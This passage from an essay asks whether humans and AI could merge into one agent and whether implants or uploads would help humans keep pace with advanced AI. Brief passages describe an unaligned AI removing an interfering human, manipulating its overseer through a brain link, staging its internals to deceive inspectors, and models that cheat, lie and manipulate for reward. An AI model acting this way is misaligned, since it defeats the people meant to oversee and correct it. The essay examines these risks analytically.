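- What one part learns can guide what the other parts do. If you see the kettle boiling, your hand, your voice and your plans can all use that fact.
- The parts serve one set of goals, even if some of those goals compete.
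- Conflicts get settled in one place. You may want both to sleep and to finish a film, but you end up doing one of them without bargaining with anybody.
- There is one subject of experience, so a single someone feels whatever is felt.

Some of these signs can be present without the others, as in people whose brain halves have been separated, twins whose brains are joined, and companies.

### Split-brain patients

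Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field, and the left half usually controls speech. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the experiments that followed. Patients who saw an object on their left typically said they had seen nothing, yet picked out the correct object with their left hand. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not explain why.

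In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) describe a boy whose right hemisphere, after surgery, chose racing driver as a future career while his left chose draughtsman. The surgery seemed to have made two agents, perhaps with different ambitions.

Later tests of split-brain patients complicated this picture. Patients can report where a flash appeared, anywhere in view, with either hand or in words. One patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and named them better when they appeared on the right, but it made no difference whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. De Haan and colleagues conclude that perception is largely split while control of action can stay unified. In daily life, patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged.

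The halves of the brain may still communicate through deeper connections the surgeon left intact, or each may have some control over both arms. They may also have learned to cue each other with tiny movements of the eyes or face, in which case there could be two agents who cooperate extremely well. De Haan and colleagues say the evidence cannot settle whether a patient has one conscious mind or two. *Visual integration across fixation* argues for one, because a patient who no longer combined the two sides automatically could still do so deliberately. Decades of experiments have not settled how many subjects there are in these patients, so the number of subjects is hard to use as a practical test.

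### The Hogan twins

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, born in 2006, are joined at the head. A thin band of tissue links their brains at the thalamus, a hub for signals from nearly all the senses. In *A case of shared consciousness*, Cochrane (2020) describes what passes across this link. Tatiana can report what Krista's eyes see while her own are covered. Krista dislikes the taste of the ketchup Tatiana eats and tries to stop her. Each twin can tell where someone is touching the other, and both seem able to control two of their limbs. Their mother says she has never seen one twin happy when the other was not.

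Yet they act as two people. They have different tastes, they quarrel, and one can sleep while the other is awake. Cochrane thinks their experiences probably overlap, so that stroking Krista's cheek produces a single sensation that both girls feel, while each also has experiences of her own. Cochrane's argument assumes that the brain produces particular conscious contents in particular places. If so, a sensation produced in one place could be available to two people. The twins' behaviour alone would fit two separate streams of experience just as well.

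The evidence is thin, since it comes from television documentaries and newspapers, and no thorough scientific report existed when Cochrane wrote. Some of it would be easy to check. The twins say they talk to each other in their heads, so Cochrane suggests asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same time.

If the reports are right, the link between the twins' brains carries sights, tastes, touch and pain, whereas a whole session of BrainNet carried about as much information as a word or two. They have also had it since birth, when brains are most adaptable. If the twins are still two agents, a faster connection will not be enough to turn a person and an AI into one. It would be most informative to observe what happens when the girls want to move a shared limb in different directions.

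### Companies

A company can act much like one agent even though its staff have separate minds. Its board settles disputes, and it can keep to a plan for decades while everyone in it is replaced.

A company's decision can differ from the one most of its directors would make. Suppose three directors each support buying a rival only if it is a good business and the company can afford it. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks it is good but too expensive, and Cleo thinks it is affordable but bad. Two of the three think the business is good, two think it is affordable, and two oppose buying it. A board that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. If the board votes only on the two conditions and acts on the results, the company buys the rival although most directors oppose the purchase.

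| | Shared information | One set of goals | One place where conflicts are settled | One subject of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patient | Partly | Apparently, in daily life | Apparently, for most actions | Disputed |
| Hogan twins | Much of what they sense | No | No, they quarrel or cooperate | Probably two, perhaps overlapping |
| Company | Partly | Officially | Yes, the board | Presumably none |

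The columns on goals and conflicts matter most for Altman's purpose. A human and an AI that shared one set of goals and one way of settling conflicts would be on the same team even if only the human felt anything. Someone deciding whether to become part of such a pair would also care whether they would still be the one having the experiences.

A pair can also look unified because one side always wins. Zohny and Savulescu, who discuss links between two people, warn that one mind could dominate while the other is "locked out". So a lack of conflict isn't enough to show that a human and an AI have become one agent. Changing what either side wants should also sometimes change what the pair does.

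### When a notebook is part of the mind

Some philosophers think that people already merge with their tools. In a 1998 paper, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and simply remembers the address. The argument runs roughly like this:

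1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
2. The notebook does the same job for Otto.
3. If two things do the same job, it shouldn't matter that one of them is outside the skull.
4. So Otto also believed it before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind.

On this argument, a book Otto could consult is part of his mind only if it meets certain conditions. *Enacting Media* gives the usual ones as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. Otto's notebook meets them because he always has it with him and acts on what it contains without checking it elsewhere.

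An AI in an implant would be even more accessible than a notebook. The trust condition is harder to meet, because language models make things up, and a user who checks every answer is treating the AI more like an adviser than a memory. A user who never checks meets the condition but risks accepting false answers. The company behind the AI can also change it overnight, a problem Otto doesn't have with his notebook.

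### An AI with aims of its own

A notebook also does nothing until someone opens it. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) found that this matters when they connected a language model to a store of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app finds the most relevant passages and passes them to the model, which writes an answer in Clark's style. They then asked whether the store was part of the model's extended mind, as the notebook is part of Otto's.

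It didn't seem to be, because the app started each search and the model only received the results. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem. One could just as well say that the model was part of the app's extended processing, since everything began and ended with the app. The three disagree about how much this matters. They point out that newer systems avoid the problem, because the language model chooses when to search or use another program.

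The same reasoning applies to a merger. If Lena calls on an AI when she needs it, the AI may be part of her extended mind. But if the AI runs most of the time and calls on Lena when it needs a human judgement, she looks more like the notebook. Their roles could reverse without any physical change to the link between them.

Unlike a notebook, AI can also help form a person's intentions. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) names this process and illustrates it with drawing and writing. For example, a tenant might start an email complaining mildly about a broken boiler. If the AI suggests asking for a month's rent back, she may like the idea and start wanting the money. She would have approved the goal, but she might never have thought of it herself.

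Whether a human and an AI form one agent depends on what happens when they disagree. Influencing each other's aims isn't enough, because friends do that too. There may be one agent if the AI's objection works like one of Lena's own doubts, which she can examine and then set aside for good, but there are two if the AI goes on steering her towards its own preference. Researchers could test this by having people change their minds halfway through a task and measuring whether the AI follows at once, even when its training rewards finishing the original task.

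*Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* says that in research on hybrid intelligence, people adjust the degree of agency for each task. On that view, Lena and her AI might be one agent when they play chess and two when they plan her career. It seems quite likely that any partial merger would vary in this way.

### The shrinking human share

Even if Lena and the AI did become one agent, that agent might not stay very human. Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, argues that AI research would keep improving the AI half while the brain stayed much the same, until human–AI cyborgs were "basically AI systems". He also thinks slow human thought is more of a limit than slow communication, which contradicts Musk's emphasis on bandwidth.

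In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav explains that the AI limits what the pair can do until it becomes better than a person at most of the work. After that, the human is the bottleneck, because people think slowly and because the AI's ideas may need translating into human concepts.

Suppose Lena makes 1,000 decisions a day, the AI starts out making 1,000 as well, and its number grows tenfold each year. After t years her share is

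1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000 × 10^t)

| Year | AI's decisions per day | Lena's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10 million | 0.01% |

Lena could stop making decisions and spend the whole day checking the AI's. If she checked decisions as fast as she had made them, she could check all of the AI's at first but only one in a thousand by year three. An implant that made her twice as fast would delay this decline by less than four months, and one that made her ten times as fast would delay it by a year.

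The growth rate is only illustrative, but shares of work can change this fast. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the AI model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's software before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The engineers who remain involved mostly direct and review the work. They were using AI as a tool and were not joined to it, so the human share can shrink just as quickly without a merger.

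### Could a small human part still set the goals?

Counting decisions ignores that some matter more than others. An airline passenger makes one decision, where to go, while the crew and autopilot make thousands, yet the plane goes where the passenger wanted. Supporters of merging sometimes compare the human part to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and motivation, and the AI to the larger, cleverer cortex that helps satisfy it.

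niplav finds the comparison leaky, because the two parts of the brain are not a weaker and a stronger optimizer with different goals. They evolved together in one body, and neither would gain anything by getting rid of the other. An AI with different goals might gain a lot from removing a human who could interfere.

For Lena to set the goals of a much larger system, at least four things would have to be true:

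- The AI does what she means, including in situations she never thought about.
- She can understand the results well enough to notice when they are not what she wanted.
- Her goals remain hers, so the AI does not obtain her approval by changing what she approves of. This is a particular worry if it can write to her brain.
- The AI accepts a change of mind even when ignoring her would make its current goal easier to reach.

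The condition that the AI do what Lena means is harder to meet than it looks. Deliberate human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits per second, so she could express at most 576,000 bits in a 16-hour day. In year four the AI makes 10 million decisions a day. Even if each were only a choice between two equally likely options, she could specify less than 6% of them. The AI would have to infer what she wanted in the rest from what it already knew about her.

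That is possible in principle, since people are fairly predictable and most small decisions follow from a few large ones. But it requires an AI that already cares about getting Lena's wishes right. niplav considers building a human into an AI to rate possible outcomes, do the long-term planning, or overrule the AI's actions. In each case, an unaligned AI would have reason to remove the human. A small human part can therefore be in charge, but connecting it to the AI would not be enough to give it control.

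### When a human partner improves the result

Experiments on human–AI teams help show how long people remain useful for more than supplying goals. The best-known early example is freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, the winning teams had the best methods of working together, not the strongest players or machines. People often cite this as proof that a human with a computer beats either alone, which was true with the programs of the time. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than people that a human who overrules one is now more likely to make the move worse than better.

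*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

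| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between given options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the pair did together. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference.

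In one of the experiments, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. If human and AI errors are independent, and the team is right whenever both are right, then when only one of them was right, the team chose the correct answer about 86% of the time for birds but only 60% of the time for reviews. Always siding with the AI on the reviews would have been right in 69% of those cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

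This makes it hard to supervise a very accurate AI. If the AI gets 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, and a careful person catches 8 of those errors but also wrongly overrules 3% of its correct answers, the team makes about 32 mistakes instead of 10. Expertise does not reliably solve the problem. A study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, cited in *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence*, found that help from AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

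These results may understate how well humans and AI can work together. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is a poor arrangement when the AI is usually right. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance. Their results were slightly positive, though again possibly by chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither could do alone, and its experiments predate today's much stronger models. Stronger models should make it harder for a human to add accuracy but easier to hand over whole parts of a job.

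More importantly, each of these experiments had a correct answer or a standard of quality that the researchers had chosen, so they can't measure what a person contributes by deciding what is worth doing. Lena might add nothing to the AI's accuracy and still be the reason it is working on her problem rather than someone else's.

### Four possible outcomes

Two questions help distinguish the possible results of a merger: who gets their way when the human and the AI disagree, and what would be left if someone cut the link. Zohny and Savulescu use something like the second question when they count dependence on shared mental content as a sign of a deeper merger.

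| Outcome | Who prevails in a disagreement | If the link is cut |
|---|---|---|
| A human with a tool | The human | The human carries on with the same goals, less effectively |
| A joint agent | A process that takes both sides into account | Neither side can carry on the shared plans alone |
| An AI with a human component | The AI | The AI carries on almost as before |
| A varied population of merged beings | It differs from one to the next | It differs from one to the next |

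All present implants belong in the top row. Rita Leggett felt she had become one with hers, but it belongs there too, because it had no aims and she made every decision.

No human and AI are known to form a joint agent. The nearest natural example is the healthy brain, whose halves work as one, helped by growing up together and being about equally capable. A human-AI agent would probably be hard to keep balanced. Unless the human's control over goals were protected, each improvement to the AI would move the pair towards being an AI with a human component.

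Schneider (2024) argues that many humans are already becoming nodes in a global brain network, and worries that separate AI services could organize themselves into larger systems that nobody understands. But someone can be a node without being a mere component. A person who uses a search engine, for example, is part of a large network but can still close the laptop and act on their own plans.

A varied population is the outcome people discuss least, but it may be the most realistic if the technology works at all. One person might use three AIs, five people might share one, and an upload might replace its poor memory for names with software. Estep, who favours merging, expects hybrids that could represent an individual or a group of any size, and calls it a bias to expect them to look human. *Mind Everywhere* also predicts composite beings that are hard to class as human or machine, and argues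 that ethics and law should accommodate them.

If that is right, "would it still be human?" will have no single answer. A hybrid might have a human body and an AI's goals, or human goals and no body. Someone who wants to merge so that human values carry on would care more about where the goals came from, while someone who wants to live longer would care more about whose experience continues. Lawmakers would have to deal with both concerns, and with practical problems too. For example, if five people and an AI become a single agent, somebody must decide whether the people still have five votes in total, and whether one of them can leave when the other four object.

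## Whether merging would help humans keep their place beside advanced AI

A merged human and AI that kept human goals would still have to compete successfully with AI systems that have no human part. Altman and Musk both expect people who merge to keep some influence and people who don't to fall behind. Nobody can test this yet, so the case depends on arguments about speed, trust and timing.

### What implants might add

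niplav, who collected arguments on both sides, lists several ways implants could help. The most obvious is to make people smarter. Writing and computers have already improved human thinking, and an implant might do as much again. Cleverer researchers might then work out how to make AI safe before anyone builds a dangerous one.

An implant might also give an AI more information about what people value. Today, people who help train chatbots often just mark one answer as better than another. Their brain activity might show that they found an answer funny, slightly disgusting and hard to believe. But researchers would have to work out what each signal meant, probably by asking the person. niplav also doubts that the brain stores what people ultimately want separately from their plans and habits, so there may be no separate set of values to read.

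Supervision could become faster too. A person who followed an AI's reasoning as it happened might notice it hiding something and stop it straight away.

Shulman expects little from enhancement. Much of the difference in ability between people comes from genes that act while the brain is developing, and those differences are hard to make up for in an adult. He thinks enhancement would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few more weeks or months at most. Any benefit would have to come from better decisions early on, such as those needed to get the first powerful systems right.

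Implants would also speed up the people racing to build AI. If safety researchers and the people building AI both work twice as fast, the danger arrives sooner and the safety researchers are no better prepared. niplav thinks this could be avoided if safety researchers got the implants first, or if the implants made people wiser as well as cleverer, though nobody knows how to do the second.

niplav's main objection is that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. Someone with an implant could rate an AI's answers or inspect its workings, but so can someone with a keyboard. If nobody knows how to supervise an AI safely by typing, doing the same thing at twice the speed won't make it safe. A temporary advantage could still matter if it came in the few months when AI was roughly as capable as its supervisors. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on implants about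 1.5 times as highly as before, but still preferred other work, such as studying what happens inside AI models.

### Connecting a brain to an AI you don't trust

People have long practice at resisting manipulation by other people's speech, but none at resisting signals sent straight into their neurons. An AI that could write to someone's brain might therefore take control of them far more easily than it could by talking. Limiting the implant to a few brain regions would help less than it seems, niplav argues, because the regions are so interconnected.

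A read-only implant avoids this danger, though the AI would still learn a lot about human psychology from it. The AI might also manipulate its supervisor through whatever they were inspecting. For example, if it knew which tools they used to examine it, it might arrange its workings to look as if it were suffering.

Together, Shulman's and niplav's points make a dilemma for anyone who wants implants to make AI safer:

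1. If the AI's goals clash with the person's, a two-way link gives it a means of manipulating them. It also has a reason to remove them, since they could interfere with its plans.
2. If the AI is trying to help, it will understand what people tell it in ordinary speech, so the link adds little.
3. The link is therefore dangerous with an untrustworthy AI and mostly unnecessary with a trustworthy one.

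The best reply is that some AI systems fall in between. An AI might have good goals but misunderstand people, or have bad goals but be too weak to act on them. With such systems, a read-only link could catch mistakes earlier. That is a reason to experiment carefully with limited systems, but not to join one's mind to a superhuman AI for protection.

### Could implants show that a leader is telling the truth?

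Shulman suggests a use for brain reading that doesn't involve merging. The leaders of the United States and China might agree to limit advanced AI, but each would fear that the other was secretly continuing to develop it. If brain reading could show that both were telling the truth, they might sign a treaty that neither would otherwise risk.

Suppose one side thinks there is a 20% chance that the other leader plans to cheat, and a test catches 95% of liars while wrongly accusing 5% of honest people. If the leader passes, the chance of cheating falls to

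0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 1.3%

That would be very useful, but no existing test is known to work that well on someone determined to beat it. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues identified every liar from brain scans until they taught the participants to make tiny, hidden movements of their fingers and toes. Accuracy then fell to 33%. A leader might also be sincere but misinformed, or lose office the next year. Brain reading could therefore add to inspections of data centres but not replace them.

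Even so, this may be the strongest strategic argument for brain reading, because it doesn't require people to keep pace with AI, and a reliable answer to one question might be enough.

### What will arrive first

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). His earlier estimates were five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention.

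Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, said in November that "Minimal AGI" would more likely than not arrive before 2028, and provisionally put the chance at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "Minimal AGI" he means an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50% chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

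Forecasts for merging are much later:

| Development | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Probably before 2028 | Legg |
| AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Hassabis |
| High-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces | Perhaps by about 2035 | Altman |
| First human brain emulation, without help from AGI | Late 2040s if all goes well, but possibly 20 to 50 years later | Schons |
| First human brain emulation, with help from AGI | At least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year | *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* |

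An older forecast also puts emulation well after AGI. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many futures with different assumptions about funding, scanning and computing. He found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, provided it is possible.

Brain implants exist, but not the kind that merging requires. Even if every participant in Neuralink's LINK trial had enrolled in November 2026, approval would come in late 2029 at the earliest, after the trial and the regulator's review, and would cover only people with ALS. If Hassabis is right about when AGI will arrive, it will come before healthy people can buy even an implant that only reads attempted movements.

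AI forecasts have often been wrong. If AGI arrived ten years later than forecast, there would be more time for implants, but still not enough for uploads on Schons's dates. With AGI's help, uploads might follow within a year or two, but by then AI might be far ahead. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warn that there could soon be billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. So merging can't be the plan for getting through the arrival of AGI unless something slows AI down.

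### Uploads as trustworthy advanced minds

Some researchers hope uploads could make the arrival of advanced AI safer, an idea Anders Sandberg and others discuss in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. An upload of a decent person would start with human values, without needing to be trained to have them. Copies of the best safety researchers might also work faster than the originals and solve in months problems that would otherwise take years. niplav thinks an upload would be more trustworthy in unfamiliar situations than an AI trained only to imitate people.

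In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder doubts all of this. Uploads would arrive after AGI and run at no more than five times human speed. An hour of an upload's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's. Researchers might train a smaller, cheaper model to copy an upload's behaviour, but it might lose the values and judgement that made the upload worth having.

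djbinder also questions whether uploads would be trustworthy. A small fault in the emulation could change someone's personality, and even a perfect copy might behave badly in such strange circumstances. Making the upload more intelligent would be a much larger change than any drug makes, and its effects might be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose structure engineers had chosen. If researchers only want to learn what people value, they can interview living people or study language models trained on human writing.

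The comparison may be too generous to AI. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published, Christiano says that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. None of the available remedies is reliable yet. If that is right, human values would be a bigger advantage than djbinder allows, though uploads would not arrive any sooner.

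djbinder therefore thinks uploads are most likely to matter if governments halt AI development for long enough to build them. Suppose such a halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, uploads take T months to build, and earlier research saves Δ months. The chance that the research makes the difference is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

With T at 12 months, this is highest when a halt lasts a year on average. A long halt gives researchers enough time anyway, and a very short one ends before any uploads are ready. Spending $100 million now might save 0.3 months, which gives a chance of 0.9% at best. djbinder takes 0.3% as more realistic, then multiplies it by three further guesses:

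- a 10% chance that uploads are useful for safety
- a 10% chance of a halt, if they are
- a 10-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe from having uploads in time

The result is a reduction in risk of about three in a million. These are rough guesses, and putting the first two at 50% each would make the reduction 25 times as large, or about 1 in 13,000.

### The case that emulation research does net harm

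*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay with a long discussion attached, makes a more serious objection. Its author would welcome a finished human emulation. The trouble is what researchers would discover on the way:

1. Before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers must learn to emulate parts of it, including some of the processes that make it intelligent.
2. Those partial results would be useful to companies building AI, which are better equipped to exploit them.
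3. A partial emulation isn't a person, so nobody could count on it to have human values.
4. Emulating a whole brain is very hard, so most projects will produce partial results and never finish.
5. Emulation research therefore does harm by default, unless it succeeds completely.

Filling the gaps with machine learning makes this worse, because each gap filled this way could make the program more capable without making it more human. A program might behave like a particular person for 30 seconds, then less and less like them as its artificial learning rules took effect.

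In the discussion, another researcher agrees about projects that aim at full human emulation but defends mapping whole brains. The researcher argues that the danger lies in how the cortex learns, and that a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about the cortex because thousands of small studies already examine it. The map would be more useful for the deeper regions behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists characterize about ten a year, a rate at which the work would take centuries. Knowing how those drives work might help engineers build a kind AI, and it isn't needed to build an unkind one.

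The essay replies that research this safe probably avoids the hardest questions about intelligence, and so won't solve the problem. It adds that AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra AI progress in return for safety, with poor results.

djbinder puts the harm much lower. If neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience, the money would speed AI up by roughly 0.2%, or less than a day for each year until AGI. The two estimates can differ so much because djbinder relies largely on what neuroscience has contributed so far, while the essay is about a project that gets close to success. With AGI perhaps two or three years away, a new project probably wouldn't get that far in time. The essay's argument would apply with more force during a long halt to AI, which is also when uploads would be most useful.

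### Competition among people who can copy and edit themselves

Suppose uploads do become common. The economist Robin Hanson worked out what might follow in *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that emulations arrive before any other human-level AI. If an upload earns more in an hour than its computer costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy. Copies multiply and wages fall until

wage ≈ cost of running a copy

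Employers would copy the most productive people, so most workers might descend from a few hundred humans. Many copies would do a single task and then end or retire to a slower, cheaper computer. Biological humans couldn't compete for jobs. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so, which would make anyone with investments rich and leave everyone else dependent on charity or the state.

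This prediction holds only if computing is cheap and uploads have no better competitor. At djbinder's prices, nobody would hire an upload for ordinary work. If computing costs halved every two years, uploads would need 11 to 15 years to match a professional's wage, and AI would be getting cheaper too. If AI comes first, its price will set the wage uploads can earn, and they may need savings or public support to keep running. People with implants would face the same competition, though nobody could copy them.

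In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman considered how copies of an uploaded mind would treat one another. Copies of one person would share memories and aims, so some might accept deletion after finishing a task if the others kept pursuing those aims. The group could keep restarting a saved version whose loyalty it had tested, and would spend little effort guarding against theft or laziness. Such groups might outcompete ordinary companies and override everyone else's values. They might also make agreements easier to enforce, for instance if two rival states staffed an inspectorate with copies of someone they both trusted.

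This depends on how people feel about their copies. Someone who regards deleting a copy as death won't agree to it. But only a few people need to be willing, because each of them can make as many copies as they can afford.

Editing takes this further. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that competition could remove what people value most about themselves. Imagine that an upload of Lena spends a tenth of her earnings on music and friends, while an edited version has lost interest in both and spends everything on making copies. If the edited version's numbers double n times, and the original's grow at nine-tenths of that rate, the original's share is

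1 / (1 + 2^(0.1n))

Starting from equal numbers, the music lovers make up about 1.5% after 60 doublings. That takes five years at one doubling a month, but would take 1,500 years at one every 25 years, which is fast for humans. Copying also passes on traits almost perfectly, whereas children often differ from their parents.

The bleakest possibility Bostrom describes is that uploads replace more and more of their minds with standard software, because it works better, until nobody is conscious and the economy carries on with no one to enjoy it. Hanson's future is less strange, mainly because he assumes minds are hard to edit, so his uploads still fall in love and need rest.

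Bostrom's result also holds only if fun is a competitive disadvantage and nobody can restrain the competition. Music might make Lena a better worker, in which case selection would favour it. Otherwise, a world government or a binding treaty could limit copying, or tax the fastest growers to support everyone else. Merging therefore doesn't remove the need for political control over advanced minds, which is much of what its supporters hope to avoid relying on.

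### Extinction or continuation

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (2026) argues that merging would itself be a way for humanity to end. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Altman thinks humans and a superhuman AI will fight for dominance unless they become one team.
2. The AI can't become a biological human, so humans would have to become digital.
3. Digital beings are not *Homo sapiens*.
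4. So Altman's best case ends the species, just as his worst case does.

Altman's essay doesn't commit him to the second step, because he also counts electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot as merging. Truthdig relies on other remarks, including a 2016 interview in which Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. That remark shows that he wants uploading for himself, but not that he wants it for everyone. People with implants would still be human and could still have children, so the argument works only against universal uploading.

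If everyone did upload, the species would end, but how bad that was would depend on the answers to earlier questions:

| The uploads are | People alive at the time | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious and the same people | Survive in another form | Their own lives |
| Conscious but different people | Die | Something like descendants |
| Not conscious | Die | Behaviour that nobody experiences |

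Those who see merging as continuation can accept that the species would end. Our ancestors of two million years ago belonged to a different species, and few people regard its disappearance as a tragedy, because we are here. *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024) adds that people began to fuse with their tools long ago. Writing changed how they think by letting them look at their own thoughts and build longer arguments, and merging would be another such step. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the researcher who defends brain maps points out that every generation hands the world to successors it can't control, hoping they will have good dispositions but not requiring a guarantee.

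This is a good reply to the claim that any change of species is a disaster. It is much weaker if the successors are unconscious, or if competition removes what we would have wanted them to inherit. The comparison with children is also imperfect, because children don't normally put their parents out of work and take over within a few years.

The reply also doesn't help people who would rather stay as they are. Truthdig predicts that the rich will reserve uploading for themselves, while *Humanity's Next Leap*, which favours merging, raises the opposite worry that market forces might leave nobody free to refuse. A legal right to stay unmerged would do little for someone who couldn't earn a living that way, so protecting that right would probably require an income that didn't depend on keeping up with AI.
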